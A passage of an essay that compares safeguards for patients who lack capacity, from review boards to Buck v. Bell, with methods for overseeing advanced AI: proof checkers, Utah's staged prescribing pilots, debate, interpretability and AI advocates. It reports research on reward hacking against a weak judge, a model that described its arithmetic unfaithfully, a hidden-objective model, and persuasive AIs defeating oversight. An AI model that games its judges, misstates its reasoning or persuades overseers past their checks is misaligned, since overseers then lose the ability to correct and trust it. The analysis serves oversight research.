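But clinicians can agree because they make the same mistake. In *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, an interview study, Swedish psychiatrists tended to equate lacking capacity with needing involuntary treatment. Two psychiatrists who thought this way would often agree, but their assessments would not protect a patient who had capacity and made a decision his doctors disliked.

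*Addressing Decision-Making Capacity in Application of Involuntary Treatment in Latvia* (Konstantinova and Olsena, 2023) found that Latvian courts had approved involuntary treatment without regularly examining patients' capacity, and that the law did not require them to examine it. *A comparison of mental health legislation from diverse Commonwealth jurisdictions* (Fistein, Holland and colleagues, 2009) compared 32 mental health laws. Of these, 22 provided for automatic independent review, but none provided for the monthly reviews that the World Health Organization suggested.

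### Patients who seem content

A patient who does not object may get fewer safeguards. From 2014, British courts treated people as deprived of their liberty if they lacked the capacity to consent to their living arrangements, were under continuous supervision and control, and were not free to leave. In England and Wales, that status entitled them to two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge their confinement in court (International Bar Association, *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*).

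The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in June 2026. It ruled that people who lack capacity under the ordinary test can still validly consent to confinement if they are aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of the situation and can show that they accept it. The government expects far fewer people to need formal authorisation as a result, according to its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026).

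A woman with dementia who lives in a locked care home may seem happy there. The ruling gives her assent legal weight and may spare her some intrusive assessments. But she may only have given up trying to leave. Under the guidance, compliance is not the same as consent, and staff should consider whether sedation or fear is keeping someone quiet. The ruling has alarmed disability charities. In January, CQC had already said that too many people were being unlawfully detained, especially on wards for older people.

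### Research that may not help the subject

Researchers face stricter rules than doctors when they work with children, because a child in a study may gain nothing from it. American federal rules require a parent's permission and also limit the risk. If a study offers a healthy child no direct benefit, it normally may not expose her to more than "minimal risk", which is roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. A review board can allow slightly more risk if she has the condition the researchers are studying. Anything riskier needs special approval from the federal government. Treatment has no such limit, since chemotherapy can be very dangerous and still be a child's best chance. A child old enough to assent can usually refuse to take part in research.

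The people who apply the limit on risk disagree about where it is. In 2004 Seema Shah and colleagues published a survey of 188 chairs of American review boards. Of these, 23% called the risk of allergy skin tests on children minimal, 43% called it slightly more than minimal, and 27% thought it was higher than that. A healthy child's protection could therefore depend on which hospital ran the study.

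Researchers may do far worse things to animals than to patients without capacity. In Britain, they need a government licence, and officials weigh the expected harm against the likely benefits. Researchers must avoid using animals where they can, use as few as possible and limit their suffering. The licence also sets points at which they must step in, often by killing the animal. European Union law forbids severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, with rare exceptions. An experiment may still hurt and kill an animal that gains nothing from it. The rules treat an animal's struggling as evidence of distress, but its refusal does not stop the experiment.

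Committees that review animal experiments can be inconsistent too. In a study the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog reported in 2001, each of 150 proposals from American universities and colleges went to a second committee that did not know the first one's verdict. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

### Boards that approved sterilisation and lobotomy

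In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise patients whom officials considered hereditarily "feeble-minded" or insane. The law had many of the safeguards described above. The superintendent had to apply to the institution's board, and the patient was entitled to notice, a hearing, a guardian and an appeal to the courts.

The test case concerned a teenager called Carrie Buck, whose foster parents had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant. She later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court approved her sterilisation by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "the rights of the patient are most carefully considered" under Virginia's procedure.

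The historian Paul Lombardo later showed how little the procedure had protected her. Her lawyer had been a director of the institution and had supported sterilisation there. He called no witnesses, although her school reports would have shown that she was an ordinary pupil. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws during the twentieth century.

Several courts had been more sceptical and struck down sterilisation laws, including New Jersey's in 1913. Virginia included hearings and appeals partly so that its law would survive such a challenge, so the safeguards helped to make sterilisation lawful.

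Lobotomy also had professional approval. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began operating on the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients. He reported that 14 of his first 20 patients had recovered or improved, but he had followed them for only weeks. José Sobral Cid, a psychiatrist who had supplied some of the patients, objected that the operation damaged their personalities. Surgeons in other countries adopted it anyway, and Moniz shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. American surgeons performed tens of thousands of lobotomies. A second opinion would have done little to protect a patient if the second doctor believed the same reports.

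Adding more reviewers does not solve this problem. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each reviewer misses 10% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three reviewers all miss the same bad plan is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But if 8% of bad plans depend on a false belief that every reviewer shares, at least 8% will be approved however many reviewers there are.

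One remedy is to include reviewers with different backgrounds. English tribunals have a lay member, and a second-opinion doctor must consult a nurse and another professional who is not a doctor. But reviewers also need to know enough to recognise a bad plan, and those who know most about psychiatry have often had the same training as the doctor they are checking.

Another remedy is to bar reviewers from authorising some treatments. Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, surgery that destroys brain tissue to treat a mental disorder requires both the patient's consent and a second opinion, so nobody can authorise it for a patient who lacks capacity, even if every doctor thinks it would help. This rule would have protected many of the people who had lobotomies, but it also rules out the operation for a patient who cannot consent and might benefit.

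Apart from such bans, these safeguards depend on at least one person who can understand why the doctor wants to act. A second-opinion doctor has to understand the reason for a high dose before she can judge it. A time limit runs out by itself, but somebody must then judge whether to renew the detention. Every reviewer failed Carrie Buck, but Lombardo could still work out what had gone wrong because he could understand the state's reasons and compare them with her school reports.

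## How an AI could be checked when its reasons cannot be followed

If people could not understand an AI's reasons, they could not review its decisions the way Lombardo reviewed Carrie Buck's case. Overseers might still be able to check something easier, such as whether a proof is valid, whether earlier patients came to harm, or whether a rival AI can find a mistake.

### Proofs that a computer can check

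In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial maps, which turn the coordinates of one point into the coordinates of another by adding and multiplying. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find.

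In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "extremely quick". A reader first calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The reader then applies the map to three points: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Because the map sends all three to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), it has no inverse. Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to equal zero, and Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

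Mathematicians can check longer arguments with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with the checker Isabelle. A checker can be far simpler than the AI that found the proof, and a persuasive explanation does not affect its result.

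People could therefore be certain of the result before they understood it. Tao retraced most of the construction in more familiar terms within a day or so, but had no fully satisfactory explanation for one step. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen could explain which terms appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

This worked because mathematicians had already stated exactly what would count as a counterexample. Hospitals can state some rules just as precisely. A program could check that a dose is below a set limit, or that a drug is not on the patient's allergy list. It could not check that a treatment is good for her, because nobody has an exact definition of what is good for a person. If someone wrote one, the program would approve any plan that met it, even if the definition left out something she cared about.

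### Trust in stages

People can also judge an AI by how its earlier patients fared. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Utah has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. It treats only adults whose acne is not severe, and chooses from a list of approved creams and gels.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives longer intervals between reviews but adds conditions. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. The AI can advance only if it agrees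 with physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a case that it should have refused or passed on. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

Utah's first prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, only renews existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). But it tightened the conditions so that Doctronic's AI now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs to advance, rather than 250 in total. This makes sense because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. The state also removed two drugs from the list,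 including the heart drug flecainide.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. If each patient has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that *n* patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if 100 patients come to no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 harmless cases, it could still be about 0.6%, which would mean 600 injuries if 100,000 people used the system. The AI would need about 30,000 harmless cases in a row to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

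Even this assumes that future patients resemble earlier ones and that somebody notices any harm. If a drug causes damage only after ten years, a one-year pilot will not reveal it.

The rule does not cover an irreversible act that happens only once. If an AI proposed to cool the planet by changing the atmosphere, there would be no earlier cases to count, and its record with acne creams would be almost irrelevant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is similarly less willing to test an AI when mistakes would be harder to undo.

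Utah's pilots also rely on physicians who understand the treatments. Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good evidence that an AI is about as reliable as a physician in routine cases. But an AI that was much better than physicians would sometimes disagree with them, and they might not be able to tell its better decisions from its mistakes. They would have to compare how patients fared, ideally in a randomised trial. After about three months, the Doctronic pilot had no reported serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

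Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies a staged approach to AI systems. People would first give important work to AIs no more capable than the best human experts, because these are easier to oversee. Those AIs would then help make more capable ones trustworthy. The essay acknowledges that people cannot effectively check how well the first AIs do this job. If those AIs did it badly, every later stage would inherit the problem.

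### Rival AIs before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. A person who could not have found a mistake alone might recognise it once the other AI pointed it out.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked. People judged 63.2% of the claims correctly before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. In other sessions, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

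*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The starting figure was low because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief. Still, 57.6% is not very reassuring, because there were only two answers to choose from and guessing at random would be right half the time. Pooling several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%.

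Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or fallacious reasoning. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick is probably less effective. But developers who trained an AI to win debates would also be selecting for effective tricks.

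In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But in early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer criticisms, until the researchers limited their length. The researchers could measure how often the judge was fooled because the problems had known answers.

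Debate may also become less reliable when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which debate did better than the other forms of oversight tested, but all of them, including debate, succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger. If the dispute depends on a step that no human can follow, the judge can only choose the AI that sounds more convincing.

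### Teaching people the reasons

Some reasons may seem incomprehensible only because nobody has taught people the concepts behind them. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published an experiment with AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for concepts that influenced its moves, then discarded those that human games already reflected and those that another program could not learn from examples.

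The researchers then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, along with AlphaZero's preferred moves. All four players did better on new positions afterwards. The study was tiny, and it had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

If a few cardiologists could learn an AI's reasons in this way, a patient could get an ordinary second opinion again. She would not have to understand the reasons herself, just as she doesn't have to understand her surgeon's. But any reason that people can learn was never strictly incomprehensible. Schut and colleagues also discarded the concepts that were too hard to teach, which are the ones that would leave overseers in the cat's position.

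The AI also has to teach honestly. Chess players can test a lesson by seeing whether it helps them win, but doctors might apply a plausible but false concept from an AI for years before noticing that it was harming patients.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers had to look inside the model to learn that this explanation did not match what it had done.

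The same methods may help to uncover a model's aims. Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result does not show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

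Rost notes that interpretability methods can find individual features in large models but do not yet explain the models' decisions. Even a complete explanation would not help if nobody could follow it, just as showing the cat its scan would not help the cat. Overseers could still ask narrower questions, such as whether what the AI tells the patient conflicts with its own calculations, or whether the hospital's costs affected its choice of treatment. These questions are worth asking, but an honest AI that cares only about the patient can still choose the wrong treatment.

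### An AI advocate

A patient who cannot follow one AI's reasons could have another AI as her advocate. The advocate would see the same information as the AI proposing the treatment, press it to answer her objections, and tell her or a tribunal if it did not answer them. An advocate for a cat could record how the cat ate, slept and hid over several months, and argue for stopping treatment if the bad days began to outnumber the good ones.

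There is little direct evidence about how well this would work, but the study of COVID-19 claims is somewhat encouraging. Rahman and colleagues found that people with mainstream views had given up a correct answer by the end of 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. A second AI that challenges the first seems to protect people from being talked out of the truth. However, the researchers told each debater which side to take, whereas an advocate would have to work out what the patient wants. When she has left little evidence, that is as hard for an AI as for any other surrogate.

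The patient would also need to know that the advocate, unlike Carrie Buck's lawyer, was on her side. If a hospital bought both AIs from the same company, the advocate could have a similar conflict of interest.

A possible legal model is a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must act in another person's interests. Rost considers this the most promising theory for AI governance because the people affected do not have to choose their fiduciary. The model therefore suits patients who cannot choose, including cats. But somebody must be able to dismiss a fiduciary who fails a patient, and Rost points out that this becomes harder when nobody understands the AI's actions well enough to notice the failure.

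### Using the checks together

Medicine already has rough equivalents of these six checks. None of them removes the need for human understanding altogether:

| Check on the AI | Similar safeguard in medicine | What people must still understand |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A fixed rule, such as a maximum dose | What exactly the computer has proved |
| Staged trust | Supervising a junior doctor less as their record improves | What counts as harm, and whether it has happened |
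| Debate | A second opinion or a tribunal hearing | The argument that settles the dispute |
| Teaching | Explaining the treatment to the patient or another doctor | The reason itself |
| Interpretability | Inspecting a hospital's records | What the patterns inside the model mean |
| AI advocate | An independent advocate | Whether the advocate is loyal to the patient |

Using several checks helps most when they make different mistakes. Rost's warning that checks can fail together applies here too, since many AI models learn from similar data. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, so it made mistakes in 10.45% of cases. If three judges this good made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong in only about 3% of cases:

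3 × 0.1045² × 0.8955 + 0.1045³ ≈ 0.03

The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, which was almost no improvement, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Using different models as judges may help. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models, but did not improve in panels of seven copies of one model. In the identical panels, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

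But different models can share an error if everyone they learn from believes it. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave flecainide and similar drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A randomised trial then compared flecainide and a related drug with a placebo. According to its 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

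Two AIs trained on the medical journals of 1985 would probably have agreed that suppressing the irregular beats saved lives, and debated only which drug to use. An AI advocate trained on the same journals might have demanded the drug for its patient. Someone who could read any of these models perfectly would have found a sincere attempt to help. The researchers in the trial discovered the error by counting deaths, which they could do without knowing why the drugs were dangerous.

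Checks can also fail together because people can be persuaded. In a debate, a lesson or a conversation with an advocate, an AI has to convince somebody, so a persuasive enough AI could defeat all three checks. An AI's good record can make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help human judges who have seen an answer from an AI they know is usually, but not always, right. Proof checkers and counts of deaths are much harder to influence with words, although an AI could still persuade people to prove the wrong thing or count the wrong outcome.

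It therefore makes sense to rely first on exact rules and on results that anyone can recognise, and to use debate, teaching and advocates for what these leave out. This would work reasonably well for a new heart drug, because doctors can start with a few patients and stop if too many die. For a single irreversible act, such as changing the atmosphere, there would be no results to check until it was too late. Overseers would have to depend mainly on interpretability, which cannot yet explain a model's decisions, and on arguments that a persuasive AI might win even if it was wrong.
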